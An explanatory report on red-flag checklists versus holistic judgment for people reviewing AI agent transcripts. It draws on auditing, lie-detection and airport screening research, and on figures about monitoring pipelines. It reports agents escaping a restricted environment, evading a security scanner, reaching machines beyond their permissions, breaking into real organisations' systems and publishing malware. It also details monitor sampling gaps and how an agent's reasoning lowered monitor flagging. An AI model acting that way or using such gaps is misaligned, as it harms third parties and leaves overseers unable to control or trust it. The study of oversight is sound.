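# Red-Flag Checklists for Human Reviewers of AI Agents: When They Help and When They Hurt

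## What human reviewers of AI agent transcripts are asked to judge

A red-flag checklist is a fixed list of warning signs that a person marks as present or absent while examining a case for deception. Financial auditors have used such checklists for decades to look for fraud. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ reviewers to read the records of AI agents and decide whether an agent has deliberately worked against its developers or users. Like auditors, these reviewers could use a checklist, or they could read the whole record and form one overall verdict without a fixed list or formula, which psychologists call holistic judgment.

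A checklist can help a reviewer catch deception if its signs are much more common in deceptive records than in honest ones, and if the reviewer uses it to collect evidence but still has to think about what the evidence means. A long list of weak signs can do harm. In several experiments where fraud was present, auditors who used a checklist judged fraud less likely than auditors who didn't. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned readers of AI agent records to use a checklist or not, so advice for them rests on inference from auditors and other professionals.

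### Agents, transcripts and misconduct

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a command line, an email account or a search engine. After receiving a task, it takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action, repeating this until it stops. The agent transcript records the request, everything the agent wrote, the tools it used and what they returned.

Transcripts vary greatly in length. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated tasks for studying sabotage and its detection, found that an agent needed about 25 turns on average to complete a task. Transcripts can also be far longer. Outside investigators collected roughly 1,300 from an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many contained millions of tokens (short pieces of text, on average somewhat less than a word), according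 to Semafor. A transcript can also be wrong. During the same incident, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts, the commands and outputs in the transcripts stopped matching what the agents had done.

Sabotage means that an agent deliberately damages the work or the safeguards in its care. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that the agent acts in secret while appearing to do its normal job. In one SHADE-Arena task, an agent has to work out from a user's emails how much she owes her friends and then pay them. A sabotaging agent also sends $5,000 to a stranger.

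Scheming means that an agent covertly pursues a goal its developers or users do not want. Scheming can involve damage, but an agent could also scheme for a long time without causing any, for instance by behaving well until it has wider access. The Decoder, reporting on a joint study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes scheming from simple error by whether the agent actively hides what it intends.

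Error and recklessness can cause the same damage. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a path has made an error. An agent that oversteps its permissions to get the user's task done is reckless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Staff had told a model to post its benchmark results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions told entrants to post publicly on GitHub, and the model got out of its restricted environment and did so. In another case, a model worked around a security scanner and plainly told the user. That case is borderline because the model concealed something from an automated check but not from the user.

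A reviewer who finds a forbidden action has therefore established a violation, but still has to work out the motive by checking what the agent knew about the limits on its task, whose goal the action served and whether its account to the user was true. The evidence may be hundreds of steps apart. OpenAI also learned from these cases that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A checklist that covers only single actions will miss that pattern.

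### How a transcript reaches a reviewer

People read only a small fraction of what agents do. Anthropic researchers say they do not have people read the traffic that automated classifiers do not flag because there is too much of it and reading it raises privacy concerns. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in one recent search, the company's first automated pass left 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination, and that the company did not find an incident from January until August.

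The first reader is therefore an AI monitor, a separate model that reads transcripts and passes on suspicious ones. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the usual sequence at companies that run agents internally. The monitor reads the transcript after the agent finishes its work, which is why the industry calls this monitoring "offline". If the monitor flags the transcript, further filters may still discard it. Any transcript that remains goes to a person, who judges whether the activity is concerning and decides how to respond. One possible response is escalation, which means passing the case to a more expert person or team.

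The number of automated stages before a human gets involved has grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four, in order: probes on the model's internal activations, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), compiles the newest public figures on how many transcripts reach human reviewers. The Anthropic figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform, where monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. About 50 a week reach human reviewers, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and, by the report's estimate, between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. For OpenAI, the report infers from the company's disclosures that between one in 10,000 and one in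 100,000 internal coding transcripts went on for review.

Monitors do not see everything either. The blog rud.is (2026) lists the sampling rates from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One monitor read every extended-reasoning output from common agent set-ups, and another read a quarter of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents. Rates for the other categories of traffic ranged from 0.02% to 5%. The reviewers at the end of this pipeline were researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

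Because of this filtering, reviewers never see sabotage that looks ordinary to the monitor, and the honest transcripts they do see have something odd about them. A sign the monitor already uses to select cases will therefore appear in most of the transcripts they review, honest or not, and putting it on a checklist will do little to help them tell the two apart. This is an inference from how the pipeline works, and no company has published the figures that would test it.

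Review speed also varies. According to Anthropic, as cited by Pistillo and colleagues, people almost always review a transcript within a week of the agent producing it. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system raised a flag within 15 minutes, a person began reading three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewing 5,000 flags from a large incident would take almost two years, though a company could presumably work faster in an emergency.

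People outside the companies know almost nothing about how well reviewers do this. Both OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence that the monitor is thorough if employees notice only blatant cases. Neither company publishes how often reviewers escalate the synthetic attacks that reach them, and GovAI asks for that figure.

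The gap may also exist inside the companies. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of human reviewers comparable to the tests of monitors. They quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarization and human review steps, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

### How well people tell sabotage from honest work

Research on detecting sabotage usually measures a reader's performance by the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If a reader gives every transcript a suspicion score, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader gets 1.

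In the SHADE-Arena study, human reviewers read 32 transcripts, 20 of which contained sabotage. Three people read each transcript, spending an average of 103 minutes on it. The reviewers reached an AUC of 0.65. On the same transcripts, Kutasov and colleagues report AUCs of 0.86 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.74 for DeepSeek's R1 and 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best AI monitor at the time, scored 0.87 on a larger set of transcripts. The humans did worse than all three models, but the gap varied widely between models, and 32 transcripts is a small sample.

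A newer study, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), gave no better result. After 90 minutes, each auditor estimated the probability that the agent transcript they were reading contained sabotage. The median estimate was 54% for sabotaged transcripts and 40% for honest ones, and the AUC was 0.59.

Readers eventually have to turn a probability into a decision about whether to flag a case. Two rates measure the results. The hit rate is the share of deceptive cases that the reader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest cases that the reader flags. Both depend on the reader's threshold, which is the level of suspicion at which they flag a case.

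A third quantity, the base rate, is the share of cases under review that are deceptive. It helps determine how likely a flagged case is to be deceptive. The table applies the study's hit and false alarm rates at two thresholds to 10,000 transcripts with a base rate of 1%, so 100 contain sabotage.

| Flag if stated probability is at least | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sabotaged transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
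|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 51% | 31% | 51 of 100 | 3,069 of 9,900 | 1.6% |
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 82 of 100 | 7,227 of 9,900 | 1.1% |

The arithmetic assumes that the rates would be the same in real work. It also depends on the base rate among the cases a reviewer sees. Monitors are meant to raise that rate by filtering out ordinary traffic, but nobody has published it for any company.

### Telling cases apart and being more suspicious

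The two rows of the table come from the same readers, transcripts and answers, and differ only in the threshold. If the second row had come from a trial of a new checklist using only sabotaged transcripts, the checklist would look like a success because the hit rate would have risen from 51% to 82%. The trial would not have shown that the false alarm rate on honest transcripts had also risen, from 31% to 73%. The readers would have become more suspicious of every transcript but no better at telling sabotaged ones from honest ones.

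Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader who flags honest and deceptive cases at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however high that rate is. The table's first row gives a d′ of about 0.52 and its second about 0.30, both low. The two rows come from identical underlying answers, so the difference also shows that d′ can be a rough measure when calculated from one pair of rates. The AUC covers every threshold and is safer when readers have given graded answers.

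If checklist users give a lower probability of fraud in a case where fraud is present, the list may have made them worse at judging the evidence, or it may have made them more trusting whether or not fraud is present. An experiment that contains only fraudulent cases cannot show which happened, and many experiments on checklists measure only the change in reviewers' estimates.

When a missed case of sabotage does far more harm than an hour spent on a false alarm, a company may well want its reviewers to flag more transcripts. But it can get that by telling them to flag at a lower level of suspicion. A checklist is worth using only if it helps reviewers catch more real cases than a lower threshold would, for the same number of false alarms.

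### Where red-flag lists come from

The best-known red-flag lists come from American auditing. The profession's Statements on Auditing Standards (SAS) set out what auditors of company accounts must do. SAS 82 identified 25 fraud risk factors, and its replacement, SAS 99, has 42, according to *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99* (Moyes, 2007).

The 42 items fall into three groups, following an older theory of why people commit fraud. Incentive covers pressures and rewards, such as a manager's bonus that depends on earnings. Opportunity covers conditions that make fraud possible. Attitude covers managers' character and their readiness to excuse what they do. The grouping was meant to address researchers' concerns that auditors would treat a long list as unrelated cues and that irrelevant items would weaken the effect of relevant ones.

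Much of the research on these lists records what auditors think of them. Moyes asked auditors to rate each of the 42 red flags on a six-point scale for how well it detects fraud, and they rated the attitude group highest. In an earlier survey that Moyes cites, audit partners considered only about a third of red flags significant predictors of fraud. These ratings don't measure how much more often a sign appears in fraudulent companies than in honest ones, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

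The three groups carry over to AI agents only in part. Opportunity corresponds to the permissions an agent holds, but thousands of honest transcripts come from agents with the same permissions. Incentive and attitude are harder to apply, because an auditor can compare the managers of one company with those of another, whereas a reviewer may be reading transcripts from many copies of a single model. The transcripts differ mostly in what the agent did and wrote, so a list for reviewers would have to draw its signs from those differences.

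### Lists of steps and lists of signs

The word "checklist" can also mean a list of steps, which is quite different from a list of red flags. On a pilot's checklist before take-off, each item names something to do or confirm, such as the position of the flaps, and the crew knows in advance what the right position is. Missing an item is a fault, and the check is complete when every item is done.

A tick on a list of warning signs does little to settle whether anything wrong happened. Many honest companies pay bonuses that depend on earnings, which is a listed sign of fraud, and a fraudulent company may show few of the listed signs. If a reviewer ticks "the agent opened a file unrelated to its task", the agent may have been snooping, opened the file by mistake, or searched more widely than it needed to. The reviewer has to decide whether the item applies, how much it should count, and what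 it means given the rest of the transcript, so two reviewers can tick the same boxes and reach opposite verdicts.

A checklist for transcript reviewers could contain both steps and signs. "Compare the agent's final summary with the tool outputs" is a step, which a reviewer either has or hasn't done. "The summary leaves out a failed test" is a sign, which might point to deception or to carelessness. Cockpit checklists are a good argument for writing down the steps, since people forget things when they are tired or rushed. They provide little evidence about whether ticking off signs leads to sounder verdicts, and the audit experiments call that use of checklists into question.

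## What makes a warning sign informative

How much a reviewer can learn from a warning sign depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of sabotaged transcripts that show the sign ÷ share of honest transcripts that show it

If a sign appears in 40% of sabotaged transcripts and 4% of honest ones, its likelihood ratio is 10. A sign with a ratio of 1 carries no information, however sinister it looks. A ratio below 1 means the sign is more common in honest work, so a reviewer who finds it should become less suspicious.

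### From a ratio to a probability

How suspicious a reviewer should be after finding a sign also depends on the base rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. Odds set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule then takes a single multiplication:

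odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

If 1% of transcripts contain sabotage, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds of sabotage from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. For example, 100 of 10,000 transcripts would contain sabotage. If the sign appears in 40 of those and 396 of the other 9,900, then 40 of the 436 transcripts with the sign contain sabotage.

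With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same sign raises the probability of sabotage to only about 0.1%. A reviewer would need to read roughly 1,000 transcripts with the sign to find one case.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, but it is weak reassurance when most sabotage doesn't produce the sign. In this example, 60% of sabotaged transcripts and 96% of honest ones lack the sign. That is a ratio of 0.625, which lowers a 1% probability of sabotage only to about 0.6%.

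The table compares three signs at a base rate of 1%. The percentages are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Sign | In sabotaged transcripts | In honest transcripts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sabotage if present | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens a file outside its task | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| Summary leaves out a failed test | 40% | 4% | 10 | 9% | 0.6% |
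| Agent writes that it will mislead the user | 5% | 0.05% | 100 | 50% | 0.95% |

Finding a stray file hardly changes the probability of sabotage, because such files are also common in transcripts without sabotage. Someone who studied only sabotaged transcripts would still put it at the top of a checklist, since it appears in nine out of ten of them. Its absence is fairly reassuring. Finding a written plan to mislead the user makes sabotage about as likely as not, but not finding one is little reassurance, because 95% of saboteurs never write one down. Reviewers can't combine several signs just by multiplying their likelihood ratios, because signs often occur together.

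A good warning sign can also become less informative when transcripts are long. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts containing reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. The median transcript has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack. Suppose a sign appears on every hacking command and on just 1% of honest commands, a ratio of 100. If honest commands trigger it independently, an honest transcript of 264 commands has a 93% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.99²⁶⁴). A transcript with a hack always shows it, so the ratio for whole transcripts is only about 1.08.

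A checklist that records only whether each sign appears somewhere in the transcript would lose almost all the information this sign provides. A reviewer who instead checked each place the sign occurred in a hacked transcript would typically find the hacking command among three or four candidates.

### What auditors believe about their flags

Auditors have rated the effectiveness of their 42 red flags, but there are no published ratios for them. Moyes surveyed 111 external and 100 internal auditors. The external auditors' average ratings ranged from 5.22 out of 6 for a known history of securities violations or fraud claims to 2.76 for new accounting or regulatory requirements. Their average across all 42 flags was 4.11, where 4 meant "mostly effective".

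Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile with how well the flags could distinguish dishonest companies from honest ones. External auditors gave a rating of 3.37 to falling customer demand and rising business failures in the industry or the wider economy. Every company in a struggling industry shows that flag, and most are presumably honest.

External and internal auditors also disagreed about 17 of the 42 flags. Moyes's significance threshold was lenient enough that about four differences would appear by chance, so most of the 17 are probably real. Few of these auditors had much feedback to learn from, as 42% of the external ones had never used a red flag to detect fraud. Only about 6% of the auditors Moyes contacted replied, and several said they lacked the experience to judge.

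NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that accounting researchers Joseph Brazel, Keith Jones and Qiyang Lian surveyed 30 auditors about the benchmarks they use to spot suspicious figures. The researchers then checked those benchmarks against 429 frauds that the US Securities and Exchange Commission documented between 1994 and 2014, and against companies with no known fraud.

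The two most popular benchmarks used only the company's own financial statements, for instance by comparing this year's revenue with last year's. Neither was a good indicator of fraud, and in some years they didn't work at all. The best benchmark, which auditors used less often, was the gap between a company's revenue growth and its industry's. Some frauds went undetected, so the "honest" group includes some fraudulent companies. This makes the comparison less clear, but it should affect every benchmark.

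The researchers attribute this to managers being able to manipulate their own accounts more easily than industry figures. Something similar may hold for AI agents. An agent writes its own reasoning and summary, but it has less control over what its tools return or how other agents handle the same task. Signs found by checking the agent's account against those outside records may therefore be more reliable than signs found in the account alone.

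### Cues to lying and the airport checklist

Psychologists have measured signs of lying far more thoroughly than auditors have measured signs of fraud, and most signs of lying are weak. *Aviation Security* (2013), a US Government Accountability Office report on an airport checklist, draws on four meta-analyses that pool more than 400 studies. People judging by behaviour correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they were equally accurate on lies and truths, a verdict of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise the probability that someone is lying from 1% to about 1.2%.

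A 2011 meta-analysis in the review found only weak correlations for the most studied cues, such as fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact. Another, from 2007, found that liars in experiments move their hands, feet and legs less, although people expect them to move more. A checklist that included restless hands would lead its users to suspect the wrong people.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, built a national programme around behavioural signs. It trained officers to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear and deception. Officers watched passengers in the queue, generally for less than 30 seconds each, and added up points for the signs they saw. Passengers who reached a threshold were sent for a search and a conversation, and the police were called if the score was higher still. The programme cost about $900 million between 2007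 and 2012.

A government-commissioned study in 2011 examined 41 of the behavioural indicators and found that 14 were linked to at least one bad outcome, meaning an arrest, a fraudulent document or a serious prohibited item. GAO repeated the analysis on all 247,630 referrals and found that 18 indicators had a positive link to at least one outcome and 20 had a negative link to at least one. A negative link means that passengers who showed the sign were less likely to have, for example, a fraudulent document than passengers who didn't.

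GAO considered the data too unreliable to show whether the indicators worked, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger. The records also covered only passengers whom officers had already selected by their points, so anyone who lacked a particular sign must have reached the threshold through others. This selection alone can make a useful sign look useless or even misleading. The same distortion would affect a study of warning signs that used only transcripts an AI monitor had flagged.

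Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Over two years, officers' referral rates ranged from zero to 26 per 160 hours of work. If two officers tick the same box for different behaviour, the sign has no single likelihood ratio to measure.

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, defended the programme by arguing that the research on lying didn't reflect airport conditions. It also cited its own study, which had found the checklist between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger. GAO replied that many of the studies on lying did involve high stakes, such as police interviews with murder suspects. It also found the comparison with random selection unfair. Officers knew which passengers they had picked at random, and those passengers started with few or no points,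 so they seldom reached the score at which officers called the police and an arrest became possible.

TSA later cut the list to 36 indicators and cited 178 sources to support them. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), 137 of these sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources offered valid evidence, and they covered eight of the 36 indicators. A company that built its first transcript checklist from incident reports and researchers' intuitions would have similarly weak evidence for its warning signs.

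### When one cue did help

Telling people about a single valid cue can work, at least when they are experienced. In *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) recruited 31 auditors with an average of 24 years in the profession. Each read, and in some cases also heard, chief executives' answers to analysts' questions on four companies' earnings calls, then decided whether each company was committing fraud. The researchers drew the calls from a pool of ten companies, five of them fraudulent, and told the auditors that half of the pool was fraudulent.

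The researchers also told half of the auditors, in a short note, that cognitive dissonance (the discomfort people feel when saying something they know is untrue) had proved a useful cue to deception in these answers. They chose this cue partly because earlier work, including a 2003 review of deception cues by DePaulo and colleagues, linked lying with negative emotion. The note didn't explain how to recognise the discomfort.

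| | Correct on fraudulent companies | Correct on honest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 43% | 83% |
| With the note | 70% | 72% |

The improvement on fraudulent companies was statistically significant and the decline on honest ones was not, although 121 judgments are too few to rule out a real decline. Part of the change was a general rise in suspicion, since auditors with the note judged companies fraudulent half the time, compared with 31% for the others. But they also seem to have become better at telling the companies apart, as d′ rose from about 0.78 to 1.11.

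With the note, the likelihood ratio for a verdict of "no fraud" fell from 0.69 to 0.42, so that verdict gave better grounds for ruling fraud out. A verdict of "fraud" was no more trustworthy than before, because its ratio stayed at about 2.5.

Stronger evidence comes from which sentences the auditors marked as suspicious. Hobson and colleagues had identified the sentences in the fraudulent companies' calls that concerned the subject of the fraud. Auditors with the note marked 32% of those sentences, while auditors without it marked 21%. Both groups marked about 15% of the remaining sentences, so the note drew attention to the relevant sentences without making auditors more suspicious in general.

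The researchers think that auditors learn over their careers to avoid making false accusations, which hurts them, and so explain away signs they can see. A reminder that a sign matters makes it harder to dismiss. This would account for the result of a separate experiment, in which the same note did not help auditing students, who caught 47% of the fraudulent companies with it and 50% without it. Students have less experience and may not yet have learned to explain signs away.

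The design favoured the cue because the researchers deliberately chose eight of the ten companies to fit it, picking frauds with high measured dissonance in the executive's voice and honest companies with low dissonance. The other two were a fraud with low dissonance and an honest company with high dissonance. High dissonance therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 4 in this sample, and it is probably a weaker sign among earnings calls in general. Still, the experiment suggests what a reviewer of AI transcripts might gain from a single sign of known value, if anyone could establish one.

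### Ordinary agents show suspicious signs too

Many obvious warning signs also appear in transcripts where the agent is only trying to finish its task. In one of several examples OpenAI gave in July 2026, a model got around a security scanner by splitting a login credential into two disguised fragments and reassembling them while the program ran. The model did this openly, but a reviewer who saw only the code, and not the model's comments to the user, could easily take it for an attempt to hide something.

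Other cases came from a test in which OpenAI replayed earlier tasks with new safeguards. When a computing resource disappeared, the model started logging in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to reach some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. In another run, a machine stalled and the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. OpenAI rated both cases as low severity.

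A checklist containing "uses more access than the task needs" or "works around a block" would catch all of these. OpenAI published examples but not rates, so outsiders can't calculate the ratios. But the more often an agent does such things when it is persistent and not scheming, the closer the ratio comes to 1. Whether the agent told the user what it did may be more informative, since scheming is covert by definition.

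### Break-ins without concealment

A list built around concealment has the opposite weakness. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left a connection open. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

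Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public Python package repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but couldn't because of another error, and it later broke into a third party's machine.

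Anthropic found that the models never tried to hide evidence of what they had done. It attributed their behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. A reviewer checking for hidden files, deleted logs and false summaries would have found none. The reviewer would have been right to conclude that the models weren't scheming, but would have missed serious break-ins if they took the blank checklist to mean that nothing was wrong.

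Signs of hacking would not have helped much either. The classifiers that stop Claude's users from carrying out cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts Anthropic tested. But because the task was to hack something, the instructions alone triggered the classifiers within the first 7,000 tokens. They would also flag honest runs of the same test.

Signs of internet access were more selective. Anthropic's search for things like public web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination, about 1.9% of those it covered, including the four incidents. If the search missed no incidents, the sign has a likelihood ratio of about 52. Even so, only about one in every 2.3 million flagged transcripts contained an incident of this severity. The sign worked as a filter for a second automated search, but a person reading the flagged transcripts would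 almost never have found one.

Such incidents were rare even in the narrower group of runs where they were most likely. Anthropic had reported in July that it found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one per 47,000 runs. At that base rate, a warning sign would need a likelihood ratio of about 47,000 to raise the probability of an incident to 50%.

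Anthropic's assessment suggests that an agent's own account of events can make a monitor less likely to flag its actions. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation, and a monitor that read this reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic also showed the tool results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

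In the internal research model's case, the monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls or results. It caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning from reviewers is no general remedy. A reviewer probably needs to look at the actions and results before reading the agent's explanation for them.

An agent's claim that its surroundings are simulated may be less informative than these incidents suggest. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, the model had taken something about the situation to be fake in every run with a severely harmful action, a hit rate of 100%. But the likelihood ratio also depends on the share of harmless runs in which the model believed the same thing. That share may well have been high, because the belief was true in these tests.

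Asking the agent questions can produce better evidence than reading alone. GAO noted that research on detecting lies has had more promising results with unexpected questions than with passive observation. Anthropic paused the recorded incidents and questioned the models. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation for the attack. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not cover them. The wording of a question also influenced the answers, so this method would need testing on honest agents too.

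### Which transcript signs have evidence behind them

No published study appears to give likelihood ratios for the individual signs of sabotage that human reviewers would see in agent transcripts. The closest work tests AI monitors on reward hacking.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) studied agents on a simple record-handling task and gave monitors up to three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, a monitor saw the instructions and the agent's final report. The next level added a full log of actions and results, and the highest added facts that a program had worked out from the log. These included whether the agent had removed items from the scope of its task and whether it had cited evidence that didn't exist or belonged to a different order. Such signs are likely to have very high ratios because they come close to the study's definition of cheating. They are therefore good candidates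 for a checklist wherever a company can define a violation equally precisely, but reviewers cannot learn from them how to recognise sabotage that takes an unfamiliar form.

Collections of labelled transcripts could supply ratios for other signs if they include honest cases. HackBench can't supply them for whole transcripts because all 169 contain hacking. TRACE, the collection in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), has 249 honest transcripts among its 517, and *RH-Detect* (2026) combines several collections with examples of both kinds. However, much of this material is synthetic, and a sign that is common in synthetic cheating may be rare in real cheating.

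The labels can be uncertain. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage detection, had an AI judge reconsider its labels for agents' individual steps. When the judge also saw the agent's private reasoning for a step, it kept 90% of its original labels in a representative sample and 85% in a set of hard cases. When it saw the whole transcript up to that step, it kept 83% of the representative labels but only 52% of the hard ones. A sign's measured likelihood ratio could therefore change considerably with how much of the transcript the person or model labeling the steps had read, especially in hard cases.

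## How ticking a list can dilute strong evidence

Even a reviewer who knew the likelihood ratio of every sign on a checklist would have to combine the ticks and blanks into one judgment, which auditors seem to find hard. One proposed explanation for the lower fraud ratings that checklist users have given is dilution, in which irrelevant details weaken the effect of strong evidence on a person's judgment.

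### Lower ratings for fraudulent companies

In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (1989), Pincus gave some auditors a questionnaire that pointed them to possible signs of fraud and had others work without one. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* (2012) describes the results in a review of earlier work. In a case without fraud, the questionnaire made no significant difference to how auditors rated the possibility of fraud. In a case with fraud, auditors who used the questionnaire rated that possibility lower than auditors who didn't.

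Pincus also included an honest company, whose ratings did not clearly fall. This suggests that users became worse at telling the two companies apart, not just more trusting. The evidence is weak, though, because a non-significant difference does not prove there was no difference, and with only one company of each kind, the questionnaire may have fitted this particular fraud badly.

*An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision* (Hayes, 2006) reports that auditors who used the questionnaire gathered information more completely and were more consistent in the number of red flags they identified. They still gave the fraudulent company lower ratings.

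Pincus offered two possible explanations. Auditors without the questionnaire may have concentrated on bad signs, while those who used it weighed a more balanced set of good, neutral and bad ones. Users may also have considered fewer relevant signs, though this is hard to reconcile with the more complete set they collected. The experiment could not show whether either explanation was right. Moyes adds that only half of Pincus's respondents said they used such questionnaires in their work, so the format may have been unfamiliar to the rest.

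Fifteen years later, Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each auditor rated the risk of fraud and then planned an audit. Some had a standard risk checklist, arranged by the categories of SAS 82, and others had none. Some also had a standard audit programme, a ready-made set of procedures. The researchers judged each plan against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

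Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme designed less effective plans than those without it, and were no more willing to consult fraud experts. The only company in the study was fraudulent, so the lower ratings could reflect worse judgment or more trust in every client.

Asare and Wright also found that auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan more effective procedures but were more inclined to consult a fraud specialist. The nearest equivalent for transcript reviewers is escalating a transcript to an expert. If a checklist lowered their suspicion in the same way, they would probably escalate fewer sabotaged transcripts.

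### How an irrelevant detail lowers suspicion

Psychologists studied dilution in students before accounting researchers looked for it in auditors. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which people made predictions about a student after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Those who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions.

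Wood explains how the same thing could happen in an audit. Auditors carry a mental picture of a typical fraudulent company, built from training, manuals and experience. When they assess a client, they compare its features with the picture. Features that match raise their suspicion and features that don't match lower it:

suspicion = weight of matching features − weight of non-matching features

Suppose a company depends heavily on debt, has strong internal controls and has changed which days it gives staff as paid holidays. Heavy debt matches the picture of fraud. The controls and the holiday change don't, but only the controls are evidence of honesty, because the holidays have nothing to do with fraud. An auditor who applied Bayes' rule would raise the odds of fraud for the debt, lower them for the controls and ignore the holidays. An auditor who only matched features would lower the odds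 for the holidays too.

A red-flag checklist describes a typical fraud, and Wood argues that it therefore encourages users to match a company's features against that description. They would look for the listed features and treat everything else they read as a sign that the company is unlike a fraud.

Tetlock and Boettger proposed a different cause. In ordinary conversation, people expect a speaker to mention only what matters, so they assume the extra facts are relevant and try to use them. In a later experiment, participants learned that the facts about a person were chosen at random, and the dilution disappeared.

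Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, doubt that this explanation applies to auditing, because auditors sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every day and don't expect a client's files to contain only what matters. A checklist is different because someone at the audit firm chose its items, so a user could reasonably assume that every item matters, including the blank ones. This is an inference, but if it holds, a checklist might cause dilution under either explanation.

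A recent experiment shows that an irrelevant detail can have a large effect even when people know the relevant probabilities. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Useful clues named one suspect. Irrelevant clues described the investigation without mentioning either suspect, and participants knew that these clues were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty (a likelihood ratio of 1).

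Participants still changed their estimate after 76% of the irrelevant clues, by an average of 14 percentage points. Many went back to exactly 50%, even when earlier clues had pointed strongly to one suspect. About 37% of participants showed a pattern like this. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant clues with messages saying there was no new information, only 9% showed this pattern, and the average change was 5 points.

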